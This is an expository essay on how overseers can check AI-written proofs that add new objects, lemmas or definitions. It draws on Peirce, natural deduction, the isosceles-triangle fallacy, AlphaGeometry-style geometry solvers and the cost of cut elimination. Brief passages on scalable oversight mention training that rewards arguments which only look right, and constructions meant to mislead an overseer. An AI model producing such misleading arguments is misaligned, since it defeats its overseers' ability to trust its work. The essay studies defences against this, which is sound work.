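# Overseeing AI arguments that introduce new constructions absent from the premises

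## What does it mean for an argument to introduce something new?

A proof can depend on an object that appears in neither its premises nor its conclusion. The standard example is the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. For a triangle ABC, the proof adds a line through A parallel to BC. A line that crosses two parallels makes equal alternate angles with them, so the angle between the new line and AB equals the triangle's angle at B. On the other side of A, the angle between the new line and AC equals the triangle's angle at C. These two angles and the triangle's angle at A together form a straight line, so they add up to 180 degrees. The proof needs the added parallel line, although the theorem doesn't mention parallels.

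When a person or program reviews an AI system's argument, the steps that only unpack the premises are comparatively easy to follow one at a time. If a step adds something new, such as a line in a diagram, a lemma, a definition or an extra assumption, the reviewer also has to answer questions such as whether the addition is legitimate and what else follows from it. Logicians have studied this difference for more than a century, and their vocabulary is useful here.

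The triangle proof is older than Euclid. Wilkins (2023), in *Study Note—Euclid’s Elements, Book I, Proposition 32*, traces it through Proclus, a fifth-century commentator, to a lost history of mathematics by Eudemus of Rhodes, who credited the Pythagoreans. Euclid's own proof, in *Elements of Geometry, Book I, Proposition 32* (edited by Thomas Heath, 1908), extends the base BC past C to a point D and then adds a line through C parallel to AB. The extended side is part of what the theorem describes, because Euclid also wants to show that the exterior angle ACD equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, but the parallel is not. Wilkins shows that the two proofs are closely related, but they add different lines, so the theorem alone does not determine which line to draw.

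### Direct steps and introducing steps

In a 1902 draft of an application to the Carnegie Institution, the American scientist and logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) divided deduction into two kinds, corollarial and theorematic. He called this distinction his first real discovery about mathematical procedure. "Corollarial" comes from the corollaries that later editors attached to Euclid's propositions, most of them obvious. Peirce wrote in his *Lowell Lecture II* (1903) that a corollarial consequence becomes evident on attentive observation. For instance, once we know that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles, we can see at once that no triangle has two right angles, since nothing would remain for the third.

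In theorematic reasoning, the reasoner considers something that the existing conceptions do not imply. Peirce wrote that neither the definition of the object under study nor anything yet known could suggest it, "although they give room for it". His example was the lines that Euclid adds to his diagrams. In his *Minute Logic* (1902), Peirce wrote that someone who draws a triangle and thinks hard about it in general terms will still not find the theorem evident, because "it is necessary that something should be DONE". One must draw further lines in geometry, or make permissible transformations in algebra, before observation can help.

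A direct step follows from the premises by unpacking their content, with no new object, claim or concept. An introducing step brings in an object, lemma, definition or hypothesis that is absent from the premises. Peirce's terms apply to whole pieces of reasoning rather than single steps, and one introducing step is enough to make a proof theorematic. In the triangle proof, the only introducing step is drawing the parallel. Everything after it directly applies known facts about angles.

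In *New Elements (Kaina Stoicheia)*, Peirce (1904) locates the addition in one step of a Euclidean proof, the "subsidiary construction". A theorem in Euclid's style opens with a general statement, then gives instructions for a diagram and states what must be shown about it. The subsidiary construction then changes the diagram, before the demonstration and a closing remark that the proof is complete. A corollary needs no construction. Peirce also required the construction to change the diagram "in some manner already shown to be possible". Choosing which line to add takes ingenuity, but Euclid meets Peirce's condition by showing, one proposition earlier, how to draw a parallel through a given point.

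Most of Peirce's writing on this subject stayed unpublished until the 1970s. Koshkin (2022), in *Wittgenstein, Peirce, and paradoxes of mathematical proof*, recounts how the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka revived the distinction in 1979, after arriving at a version of it in his own work. Hintikka held that a step goes beyond the premises when it makes us consider new individuals, which are particular things of the sort the argument is about. Suppose the premise is that every person has a parent. The conclusion that Ann has a parent involves two people, and the premise already related people two at a time. To conclude that Ann has a grandparent, we have to give the parent a name, say Ben, and apply the premise again to Ben. We now have to relate three people to one another. Hintikka called such reasoning synthetic, after Kant.

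Panahy (2023) explains in *Synthetic proofs* that adding a variable to a logical proof is much like adding a point or a line to a geometric figure. Hintikka attributed such additions to one rule of inference, existential elimination, which lets a reasoner who knows that something of a certain kind exists name it and argue about it. Panahy adds a rule that Hintikka missed, which lets a reasoner prove a claim about everything by picking an arbitrary thing and reasoning about that. Panahy also widens the account so that introducing a new property or relation among individuals already under discussion can make a step synthetic.

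Even so, counting individuals misses a good deal. Koshkin points out that steps that introduce something new also occur in propositional logic, which has no individuals to count. There, the intermediate formulas contain letters or connectives that are new to the argument. Logicians have since proposed several other measures of how much new material a proof uses. For oversight, it seems more useful to ask what kind of thing an argument introduces.

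### Five things a step can introduce

| Introduction | What it is | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Witness | A specific object that shows that something of its kind exists | The number 641, as proof that 2³² + 1 has a factor other than 1 and itself |
| Auxiliary object | Something that the arguer constructs and uses, and that is absent from the conclusion | The line through the apex of the triangle |
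| Lemma | An intermediate claim with a proof of its own, which helps to prove the conclusion | "Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor", on the way to showing that there are infinitely many primes |
| Definition | A new concept, or a name for one | Calling the squares of a plain eight-by-eight grid black and white by turns, to show that dominoes cannot exactly cover the grid once two opposite corners are gone |
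| Auxiliary hypothesis | An extra assumption that the arguer must later prove, discharge or openly declare | Supposing that the square root of 2 is a fraction, in order to reach a contradiction |

These are roles, and one object can fill different roles in different arguments. When Euclid shows how to draw a parallel through a given point, the line he draws is a witness because it demonstrates that such a line exists. In the next proposition, a theorem about angles, a line of the same sort is an auxiliary object, and people can use the theorem without knowing about the line. Long proofs mix all five roles. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2, which a schoolchild can understand. Koshkin cites the elliptic curves and modular forms in Andrew Wiles's proof to indicate how many concepts can enter between a simple statement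 and its proof.

Peirce distinguished definitions from postulates, though both can begin with "let" or "suppose". A definition analyses a term without asserting that anything exists. A postulate is a starting assumption, which one may adopt freely as long as it conflicts with no earlier postulate and no principle about what is possible at all. Somebody who defines a "perfect cube-splitter" has not yet claimed that one exists. If the next line of the argument begins "take a perfect cube-splitter", it assumes that one does, and that claim needs support.

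Peirce also singled out one way of making new concepts that he thought indispensable but easy to abuse. It turns a statement about what something does into a statement about an additional thing it has. His usual example was the move from "opium puts people to sleep" to "opium has a dormitive virtue", an old joke about empty explanation. Mathematicians make the same move whenever they treat an operation as an object with properties instead of just applying it. Peirce counted all collections as abstractions of this kind. He held that mathematics could not reach its most practically important results without such abstractions, and concluded that logic must distinguish sharply between good and bad ones. This is hard because both have the same grammatical form, as the opium example shows.

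### Additions that need new principles

Peirce's category of theorematic reasoning is broad enough to include both drawing a parallel line and inventing set theory. Koshkin divides it further, using a distinction from Levy. Some new ideas follow from principles that people have already adopted, perhaps tacitly. Others require new principles, because the accepted ones, in Peirce's phrase, do not even give room for them. Euclid's auxiliary lines and clever substitutions in algebra belong to the first group. Levy's examples of the second are Fermat's method of infinite descent, a form of mathematical induction, and the general form of Cantor's diagonal argument, which shows that any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members.

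Cantor's argument relies on the rule that two sets are the same size when their members pair off exactly. For infinite sets, that rule contradicts Euclid's axiom that the whole is greater than the part, because the even numbers are only part of the whole numbers yet pair off with all of them. Bernard Bolzano, a forerunner of Cantor, rejected the rule for that reason, and Koshkin notes that mathematicians later found other measures of infinite size that keep Euclid's axiom. A reader could therefore follow every step of Cantor's reasoning and still reject the rule. A reader who rejected Euclid's parallel, however, would also have to give up something Euclid had already established.

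Formal logic has a counterpart to Levy's distinction. A conservative extension is an addition to a theory that proves no new theorems among the statements the old theory could already express. Adding the word "prime" and its definition to the language of arithmetic, for example, may make proofs much shorter. But anyone can rewrite those proofs by replacing the word with its definition, so the addition proves nothing new in the original language. A non-conservative extension does prove new theorems in the original language. Koshkin's example is a strengthened form of Ramsey's theorem, which concerns patterns that must appear in any colouring of a large enough network. First-order arithmetic, the usual formal theory of the whole numbers, can neither prove nor refute this statement, but ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves it.

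Whether a step requires a new principle depends on the background system. The triangle proof uses Euclid's result about alternate angles, which relies on his fifth postulate, the one about parallels. In a geometry without that postulate, we can still draw a line through the apex that never meets the base, but the alternate angles on both sides need not be equal, so the theorem does not follow. To accept the proof, a reader who starts from that weaker geometry would have to add a principle that a reader of Euclid already accepts. The background also depends on mathematical practice. Koshkin observes that number theorists did not regard Wiles's proof as a departure in principle, because they do not confine themselves to first-order arithmetic.

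The difference between direct and introducing steps is also a matter of degree. Haaparanta (2002), in *On Peirce's Methodology of Logic and Philosophy*, finds that deduction for Peirce always passes from a general statement to a singular one, even when no auxiliary construction is necessary. We reason about "triangles" by setting down one triangle and calling it ABC, which is already a small introduction. A proof also isn't routine just because a mechanical method exists. A procedure can in principle decide every statement in elementary Euclidean geometry, but it is far too complex to run in general, so people still look for a helpful line to add. Koshkin compares the differences to the growth of a heap, where no particular grain marks the beginning of the heap. I would not infer from this that the distinction is empty, because multiplying two numbers is very different from devising the proof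 of Fermat's Last Theorem.

An argument that stays within accepted principles can still change what a concept means. Karl Weierstrass constructed a function whose graph is unbroken everywhere but has a definite slope nowhere. The function satisfied Augustin-Louis Cauchy's existing definition of continuity, yet as Koshkin recounts, it changed how mathematicians understood continuity.

### Who oversees such steps

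Four kinds of overseer might check an argument written by an AI. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a fully formal proof follows the rules. A human referee reads a manuscript, usually for a journal, and judges whether its argument is correct and worth publishing. An AI verifier is a model that reads an argument in ordinary language and judges its correctness or locates its errors. A debate judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides between two AI systems that argue opposing sides. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, the general name for methods that help a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI system on tasks the overseer could not do and cannot reliably judge unaided. Without these methods, people would have to trust the AI's answers on such tasks, and training could reward arguments that only look right.

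The difference in ability between an overseer and a stronger system matters most at steps that introduce something new. A weaker overseer can often follow a direct step that it would not have thought of, because the premises contain everything the step uses. An introducing step draws on whatever the stronger system knows or has found by search, so the overseer cannot work out from the premises what should come next. Sometimes this does no harm. The line through a triangle's apex parallel to its base, for example, is hard to think of but easy to check. A false lemma in an unfamiliar field, or a definition that subtly differs from the usual one, may be hard both to think of and to check. The overseer also faces four separate questions, and may be able to answer only some of them: whether a step is valid, whether the result means what it seems to mean, whether anyone could find a flaw if there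 were one, and whether anyone understands the argument. For example, a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid even if no person has read it.

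## What must be checked when a new object, lemma or definition appears?

The rules of natural deduction show what a reviewer has to check when an argument introduces something new. Natural deduction is a style of formal logic that follows the way people argue, including assuming something to see where it leads. Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski described it independently in 1934, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) sets out its rules. In the table below, A(t) means that the object t has the property A, ∃x A(x) means that something has it, H → C means "if H, then C", and ↔ means "exactly when".

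| Introduction | What to check | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Witness t | t really has the property | From A(t), infer ∃x A(x) |
| Auxiliary object a | Such an object exists, and the argument uses nothing else about it without proof | From ∃x A(x) and a derivation of C from A(a), infer C, provided that the name a is fresh |
| Lemma L | L has a proof, and the goal follows from L | From L and L → C, infer C |
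| Definition of P | The defining condition D is meaningful and does not rely on P | P(x) ↔ D(x), where P is a new word |
| Auxiliary hypothesis H | The argument proves H, discharges it or openly declares it | From a derivation of C from H, infer H → C |

A witness is usually the easiest of these to check. A reviewer can confirm that 641 is a factor of 2³² + 1 by multiplying it by 6,700,417 to get 4,294,967,297, which equals 2³² + 1. The check is the same whether the 641 came from a mathematician, a computer search or a lucky guess. Checking is harder when the property covers infinitely many cases. If someone claims that a particular number is larger than every solution of some equation, the reviewer needs a proof, because no single calculation can confirm it.

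The rule for an auxiliary object is existential elimination, which Hintikka emphasised. The object's name must be fresh, which means that it does not appear in the premises, in any other assumption still in force, or in the conclusion. If we know that some whole number is even, we may call it n but not 7, because 7 already has properties of its own. If we also know that some number is odd, we can't call that one n as well, or we would "prove" that some number is both even and odd. Similarly, when we prove something about all triangles by reasoning about one triangle, T, we must not have assumed anything special about T.

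Even logicians have got this wrong in print. Some textbooks replace the standard rules with two shortcuts, one from "something is A" to "a is A" and another from "a is A" to "everything is A". Without restrictions, the shortcuts allow us to infer that everybody is a thief from the fact that somebody is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving Copi's 1954 textbook went through several editions with different incorrect versions of the restrictions. Kit Fine later gave a simple algorithm for checking that a proof obeys the correct ones, so a program can do the checking.

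A lemma needs two checks, which different people can carry out. Take the lemma that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. One reviewer can check its proof. Another can take it for granted and check that it yields infinitely many primes: multiply together any finite list of primes, add 1, and the result must have a prime factor that is missing from the list. If the lemma were false, the second reviewer would find nothing wrong. Someone also has to make sure that the lemma's own proof doesn't use the theorem it is supposed to support. (Logicians can often rewrite a proof without its lemmas, but the new version may be far longer.)

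A definition can be faulty even though it asserts nothing. Suppose an author defines the "weight" of a fraction as its numerator plus its denominator. Then 1/2 has weight 3 and 2/4 has weight 6, although they are the same number, so weight is not well defined for numbers. A circular definition can even produce a contradiction, as when we call a number "lonely" exactly when it is not lonely. A definition may refer to itself only if each use goes back to a simpler case and the process eventually stops, as when we define n! as n × (n − 1)! and set 0! to 1.

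*The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (Bordg, 2026) describes a logical framework, built in the proof checker Lean, in which adding new vocabulary preserves soundness. Soundness means that whatever the system proves is true wherever the axioms are true. This guarantee covers the rules of inference, so it would not protect against a false axiom about the new vocabulary.

The main task in checking a hypothesis is to track what depends on it. In a notation from Patrick Suppes's 1957 textbook, every line of a proof carries labels for the assumptions behind it. In the proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, the supposition that it is a fraction gets a label, and every line derived from it carries the same label, including the contradiction. The final line, that the supposition is false, drops the label. If the last line of an argument still carries a label for anything other than an original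 premise, the argument has shown only that its conclusion holds under an extra assumption.

### The proof that all triangles are isosceles

Many mistakes with new objects come from using more about the object than anyone has established. A famous example is a false proof that every triangle is isosceles, meaning that it has two equal sides. Take any triangle ABC. Draw the line that bisects the angle at A, and draw the line that crosses BC at right angles through its midpoint D. If these lines coincide, the triangle really is isosceles. Otherwise they meet at a point P, and the usual drawing puts P inside the triangle. From P, drop perpendiculars to the lines AB and AC, and call the points where they land E and F. The proof continues:

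1. Triangles APE and APF have equal angles and share the side AP, so AE = AF and PE = PF.
2. Triangles PDB and PDC have right angles at D, share the side PD and have DB = DC, so PB = PC.
3. Triangles PEB and PFC have right angles at E and F, with PE = PF and PB = PC, so Pythagoras's theorem gives EB = FC.
4. Therefore AB = AE + EB = AF + FC = AC.

The first three steps are correct. Step 4 adds the lengths as if E lay between A and B, and F between A and C. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *All triangles are isosceles* proves that P falls outside the triangle whenever AB and AC differ. Exactly one of E and F then lies between two corners of the triangle.

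Suppose AB is 4, AC is 6 and BC is 5. The bisector from A cuts BC in the ratio 4 to 6, so it crosses BC 2 units from B. The midpoint D is 2.5 units from B. The bisector slants towards C as it descends, so it meets the perpendicular through D below BC, outside the triangle. Then E lies on the extension of AB, 1 unit beyond B, while F lies on AC, 1 unit short of C. AE and AF are both 5, and EB and FC are both 1, as the proof requires. But AB is AE − EB, which is 4, while AC is AF + FC, which is 6.

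The argument can still reach its false conclusion when P is correctly placed outside the triangle. UC Riverside's *The isosceles triangle fallacy* considers a second wrong drawing, with P outside the triangle and both E and F beyond the ends of their sides. Both additions in step 4 then become subtractions, and AB again comes out equal to AC.

The construction of P is sound, since the two lines do meet and P is their intersection. The proof goes wrong because it takes the positions of E and F from the picture without stating or proving them. If we state those positions as a hypothesis, the same four steps correctly prove that the triangle is isosceles when E and F both lie on the sides. It follows, as UC Riverside points out, that in a triangle with AB and AC unequal, at least one of E and F must lie off its side. A reviewer who compared every line of the fallacy with the drawing would approve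 all of them, because the error is in a side condition of the construction and the drawing hides it.

Euclid's axioms do little to rule out this fallacy. Geometry notes from East Tennessee State University use it to illustrate his weak treatment of order, meaning which points lie between which others. For example, Euclid often took for granted that a line entering a triangle through a corner leaves through the opposite side, which modern textbooks prove as the crossbar theorem. *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (Avigad, Dean and Mumma, 2008) models his proofs with one set of rules for constructions and a separate set for inferences from diagrams.

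*Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometry program whose rules include such conditions. The rule for dropping a perpendicular from a point a to a line bc requires that a, b and c do not all lie on one line. The program's version of the angle bisector theorem lists "d is between b and c" among the premises. Under such rules, step 4 of the fallacy would fail until someone had established where E and F are.

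### Constructions proposed by a language model

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, January 2024) presented AlphaGeometry, which divided the work of proving theorems between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine started from the premises and applied a fixed list of geometric rules, together with algebra on angles, ratios and lengths, until it could derive nothing more. It could not add a point to the diagram. If it had not reached the goal, the language model proposed a construction, such as a point X that makes ABCX a parallelogram. The engine then tried again with the enlarged diagram, and the two programs took turns until they had a proof or reached a limit.

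The simplest example is proving that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine gets stuck until the model supplies the midpoint D of BC. The engine then completes the proof using BD = DC and the fact that B, D and C lie on one line.

The language model learned to make such suggestions without seeing any human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, had the engine derive everything it could, and traced each derived fact back to the points that its proof used. If the proof used a point that was not needed to state the fact, that point became an example of an auxiliary construction. Of 100 million synthetic theorems, about 9 million had at least one auxiliary construction. The program also removed groups of points one at a time and reran the engine, to discard any constructions the proof didn't need.

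The test set had 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary school students. The engine solved 14 alone, 18 with constructions from hand-written rules, and 25 with constructions from the language model. GPT-4, which had to write entire proofs by itself, solved none.

AlphaGeometry is now mainly of historical interest. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that its successor, AlphaGeometry2, solved all 30 problems, while the new engine alone solved 15. On a larger set of 50, covering every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, the full system solved 42 and the engine alone solved 16.

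AlphaGeometry2 relied on trying many suggestions. Of 26 problems that needed auxiliary constructions, the language models solved only 2 when they gave their single most likely answer and 9 when they drew 32 varied samples. The system's other solutions came from a much wider search.

One of its successes was problem 4 of the 2024 contest, which concerns a triangle ABC and the centre I of its inscribed circle. The system added a point E on the line BI such that AEB is a right angle. The reason for adding E is hard to see, but E clearly exists, because it is the foot of the perpendicular from A to BI. It creates pairs of similar triangles that connect the two angles in the problem. The system found its solution within 30 seconds, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave the solution full marks.

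### Constructions without a neural network

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, December 2025) presents HAGeo, a system that works without a language model. HAGeo calculates coordinates for the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on an existing circle. In each attempt, it adds at most six points, chosen at random from the candidates, and runs a symbolic engine on the result. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems. When random points replaced the heuristic ones, the engine still solved 25.

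| Symbolic engine | Solved alone, of 30 | Source of added points | Solved with added points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGeometry | 14 | Hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 14 | Language model | 25 as published, 24 after a correction |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 15 | Several language models | 30 |
| HAGeo | 15 | Random choice | 25 |
| HAGeo | 15 | Heuristics | 28 |
| Euclid-Omni | 16 | Language model | 22 |

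We can't tell from the table which source of points is best, because the engines and the amounts of search differ. For example, HAGeo's engine runs about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's, so it can try more bad guesses in the same time. Duan and colleagues also compared the systems on 409 problems that are harder on average. HAGeo solved 263 with 2,048 attempts per problem, random points solved 204, and AlphaGeometry solved 177. However, AlphaGeometry had a much narrower search in this comparison than in its original test. Good heuristics clearly beat random choice on the same engine, but the evidence that they beat the language model is weaker.

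Checking validity does not require knowing why the model suggested a point or whether the model is trustworthy. The engine receives the point and a description of how to construct it, and has to derive the theorem from those. If the point exists but is useless, the engine fails to reach the goal and the system loses only some time. If the point cannot exist, a suitable check rejects it. Chervonyi and colleagues built such a check for proofs written entirely by their models, and it flags a point defined as the intersection of two parallel lines as invalid. This is a strong form of oversight, because even a bad construction meant to mislead the overseer could only waste computing time.

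It works only if the engine's rules are correct, including their side conditions. Duan and colleagues found an invalid step in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs, for problem 1 of the 2020 contest. The step treats angles ONM and ONE as equal. That would follow if M, N and E lay on one line, but the proof never establishes that they do. This is much the same mistake as in the isosceles fallacy, but here a program made it in a supposedly mechanical deduction step. Duan and colleagues suspect an implementation error, and had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's own proofs by hand.

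Trinh and colleagues also had an expert grade the solutions from 2000 and 2015, but the faulty one was not among them. Bordg observes that AlphaGeometry's engine has no formal proof of soundness, and that its geometric rules are theorems that programmers entered as true. A correct verdict therefore depended on programmers writing each rule correctly and on the program applying it only where it holds.

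Another possible weakness is that these engines test some side conditions by calculating coordinates for a diagram and inspecting the result. An accurate diagram would expose the isosceles fallacy by showing E beyond B, but it would show only one case. If AC were the shorter side, F, not E, would lie beyond the end of its side. Li and colleagues note that the same sequence of constructions can produce different arrangements when the coordinates change, so a fact true in one diagram may be false in another. AlphaGeometry2's proofs include some of these conditions, for example that two points are distinct or that two triangles have their corners in the same clockwise order. A reader can then see which facts came from the diagram.

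### Why geometry is a favourable case

Checking an added point is easy because the usual constructions, such as midpoints, reflections, intersections and perpendiculars, each have a simple condition for existing. Testing whether the point helps is also quick. On a benchmark of 25 problems, Chervonyi and colleagues cut the engine's running time from about 1,180 seconds to under 4. With an engine that fast, a system can make thousands of poor suggestions and still find a proof.

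The contest also fixes the theorem in advance. The added points do not appear in the conclusion, so nobody has to decide whether they are interesting or capture the right idea, as they would with a new definition. The answer can also be checked without auxiliary points, by turning the geometry problem into polynomial equations. Trinh and colleagues say that such algebraic methods can in theory decide all 30 problems, although an existing program for one of them, Wu's method, solved only 10 when given 48 hours per problem.

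AlphaGeometry2's specialised language covers only 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The rest involve things like inequalities, solid geometry or an unspecified number of points. Ju and Dong (2026) conclude in *AI for Mathematics* that systems of this type depend on an engine built for one field and on the ability to generate large amounts of synthetic data, and may not transfer to other fields without substantial changes.

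Bordg identifies a more basic obstacle, which is that AlphaGeometry's rules cannot express merely that an object of some kind exists. They can express only that if certain facts hold of some points, then another fact holds of them. Olympiad geometry can manage without existence statements because its language has a ready-made construction for nearly every object a solver might want. Such statements are common in more advanced mathematics, where the proof that an object exists may be the hardest part of the argument to find and check.

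## Why not demand arguments that use only what the premises contain?

An overseer who distrusts steps that introduce new constructions could refuse to accept them, but the resulting arguments can be too long for any person or machine to read. The AI system would have to argue in terms that already occur in the premises and the conclusion, so the overseer would never meet an unfamiliar lemma or concept. Gentzen proved in 1935 that in pure logic it is always possible to argue without lemmas, but doing so can make an argument too long to read.

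### Removing lemmas from a proof

Gentzen expressed the use of a lemma as a single rule, called cut. If Γ stands for the premises and ⊢ means "proves", the rule is:

From Γ ⊢ A and Γ, A ⊢ C, infer Γ ⊢ C.

By the cut rule, if the premises prove the lemma A, and the premises together with A prove C, then the premises alone prove C. The lemma doesn't appear in the final line, so a reader who sees only that line can't tell what A was. In Gentzen's other rules, every formula that goes in reappears in the result, perhaps as part of a longer formula. Every formula in a proof without cuts is therefore a piece of the premises or of the conclusion, with particular terms in place of variables. Logicians call this the subformula property, and it comes close to what the suspicious overseer wants.

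Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem states that every proof in pure first-order logic has a counterpart without cuts. Buss's *Introduction to Proof Theory* gives a mechanical procedure for finding it, which repeatedly replaces a cut on a complicated formula with cuts on simpler ones. When a cut uses a lemma of the form "something has property B", the lemma's proof supplies one or more candidates for that something, t₁ to tₖ. (There may be several, because a proof can show that one of two objects has B without settling which.) The proof that uses the lemma reasons about an unspecified object a that has B. The procedure makes k copies of this proof and replaces a with t₁ in the first copy, t₂ in the second, and so on. This removes the auxiliary object and gives the reader k particular arguments instead of one general argument.

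A lemma in pure logic never proves anything that was unprovable without it. As long as somebody checks the lemma's own proof, the lemma can't introduce a false conclusion, so banning lemmas would only keep the content familiar, without making the conclusions any more reliable.

Even that benefit is incomplete. A cut-free proof can still contain witnesses that do not appear in the premises, because the rules let the prover substitute any term of the language for a variable. The theorem also needs adjusting outside pure logic because, as Buss explains, when a proof starts from further axioms, such as those for equality, it may be impossible to remove the cuts that involve them.

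### The price of removing them

Making copies is expensive, because the copies may contain further cuts that require further copying. Buss measures the growth with a function that stacks up powers of 2:

| Number of 2s in the tower | Value |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2² = 4 |
| 3 | 2⁴ = 16 |
| 4 | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 |
| 5 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits |
| 6 | A number whose count of digits is itself 19,728 digits long |

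Suppose a proof has s inferences, not counting trivial ones such as reordering, and its lemmas nest connectives and quantifiers at most d deep. Buss shows that a cut-free version exists with fewer inferences than a tower of 2d + 2 twos with s on top. In the mildest case, d is 0 because every lemma is a bare statement without connectives or quantifiers. Even then, a proof with 10 inferences has a bound of 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸. Most proofs will fall far below their bound.

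Some come close to it, however. In 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems that have short proofs with lemmas but whose cut-free proofs all grow like towers. A later paper by Buss sharpened the result, showing that the height of the unavoidable tower nearly matches the depth of the lemmas. Therefore, no cleverer procedure could avoid this growth in general.

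A small example shows where the towers come from. Suppose that a property P holds of 0, that it holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, and that we have the usual rules for addition and powers of 2. We want to prove that P holds of 65,536. A cut-free proof can apply the second premise only to particular numbers, to get from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on. It needs all 65,536 of these steps, because if it left out the step from 999 to 1,000, for example, everything it used would also be true of a property that holds only of the numbers up to 999.

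Now suppose we allow a lemma. Call x a "jump number" if, for every y, P holds of y + 2ˣ whenever it holds of y. Then 0 is a jump number, because 2⁰ is 1 and the premises let us move up by 1. If x is a jump number, so is x + 1, because two jumps of 2ˣ make one jump of 2ˣ⁺¹. Applying this rule 16 times shows that 16 is a jump number, so a single jump from 0 takes us to 2¹⁶, which is 65,536.

We can also apply the trick to the property of being a jump number. 0 is a jump number, and whenever a number is a jump number, so is the next. We assumed only the same two things about P, so we can define jumps between jump numbers and show that 16 is a jump number in 4 steps instead of 16. A third level of jumps reduces the 4 steps to 2. Each new level lengthens the argument by a fixed amount and adds another 2 to the tower of exponents that we can reach. None of these statements about jumps is part of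 the premises or the conclusion, so the subformula property would rule out all of them.

The logician Harvey Friedman uses a similar theorem, about a tower of eight 2s, in an exchange reproduced in *Explosion and Cut Required* (Heck, 2022). Friedman estimates that the proof with lemmas takes about ten pages of ordinary mathematical text, and that a proof with the subformula property would not fit into the solar system. Heck points out that the philosopher George Boolos had already made a version of the argument. *Don't eliminate cut* (Boolos, 1984) compares natural deduction with the method of trees, a cut-free system taught in many logic courses. Boolos thought the most significant advantage of natural deduction was that it allows "the development and utilization within derivations of subsidiary conclusions", that is, lemmas.

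### Lemmas without new concepts

An overseer might therefore allow lemmas but insist that they use the vocabulary and the logic of the problem. Another of Boolos's examples, from 1987, shows that this can be just as costly. It has five premises. Three of them define a function f on the numbers from 1 upwards:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The other two premises state that a property D holds of 1 and that it holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x. The conclusion is that D holds of f(5, 5).

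The function f(n, x) doubles x when n is 1, gives 2ˣ when n is 2, and gives a tower of x twos when n is 3. But f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. The conclusion is obviously true, since D holds of 1 and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. Yet Boolos proved that any derivation of it in a standard system of first-order logic must contain more than f(4, 4) symbols. This bound applies to ordinary natural deduction, which allows lemmas.

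*Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) puts a derivation in second-order logic at a page or two. First-order logic can generalise only about things, while second-order logic can also generalise about their properties. This lets us define a number as "reachable" if it has every property that belongs to 1 and passes from each number to the next. We can then prove by induction that f(n, x) is reachable whenever n and x are. Since 5 is reachable, f(5, 5) is too. D belongs to 1 and passes from each number to the next, so it holds of f(5, 5).

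Automated provers connected to the proof checker Isabelle fail on this inference without help. Once a person supplies two definitions that don't occur in the problem, one of which expresses much the same idea of reachability, the provers find the remaining steps. AlphaGeometry's engine behaved similarly when it received a useful point, but here the addition is a concept and a stronger logic to express it in. An overseer has to accept generalisation over properties to count the short proof as a proof.

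### Pigeons and holes

The pigeonhole principle suggests that a ban would be impractical even for problems without the enormous numbers in the examples so far. The principle states that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. For any particular n, propositional logic can express this with a variable p(i, j) for "pigeon i is in hole j". The premises state that each pigeon is in at least one hole and, for every hole and every pair of pigeons, that the two are not both in that hole. The task is to derive a contradiction.

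Resolution is a proof system with one rule: from "x or A" and "not x, or B", infer "A or B". Its conclusions are all lists of alternatives made from the original variables and their negations, so it satisfies our overseer. It can also refute any contradictory set of such premises. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle must grow exponentially with the number of pigeons.

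In 1976, Stephen Cook had already found a way around this, by defining new variables. He reduced the problem with n + 1 pigeons and n holes to one with n pigeons and n − 1 holes. The definition, for each remaining pigeon i and remaining hole j, is:

q(i, j) ↔ p(i, j) or (p(i, n) and p(n + 1, j))

We remove the last pigeon and the last hole. Any pigeon that was in the last hole moves to the hole the last pigeon left. The variable q(i, j) means that pigeon i is in hole j after this move.

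The proof then has to derive the premises of the smaller problem:

1. Each remaining pigeon has a hole. If pigeon i was in one of the first n − 1 holes, it still is. Otherwise it was in hole n. The last pigeon cannot have been there too, so it was in some earlier hole j, and pigeon i moves to j.
2. No remaining hole has two pigeons. Suppose that pigeons i and k are both in hole j after the move. If neither has moved, they shared hole j to begin with. If only k has moved, then i shared hole j with the last pigeon. If both have moved, they shared hole n. The original premises rule out all of these cases.

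The q variables therefore satisfy the same kind of premises as the p variables, with one pigeon and one hole fewer. Repeating the reduction leads to two pigeons in one hole, an obvious contradiction. The size of Cook's proof grows roughly as n⁴.

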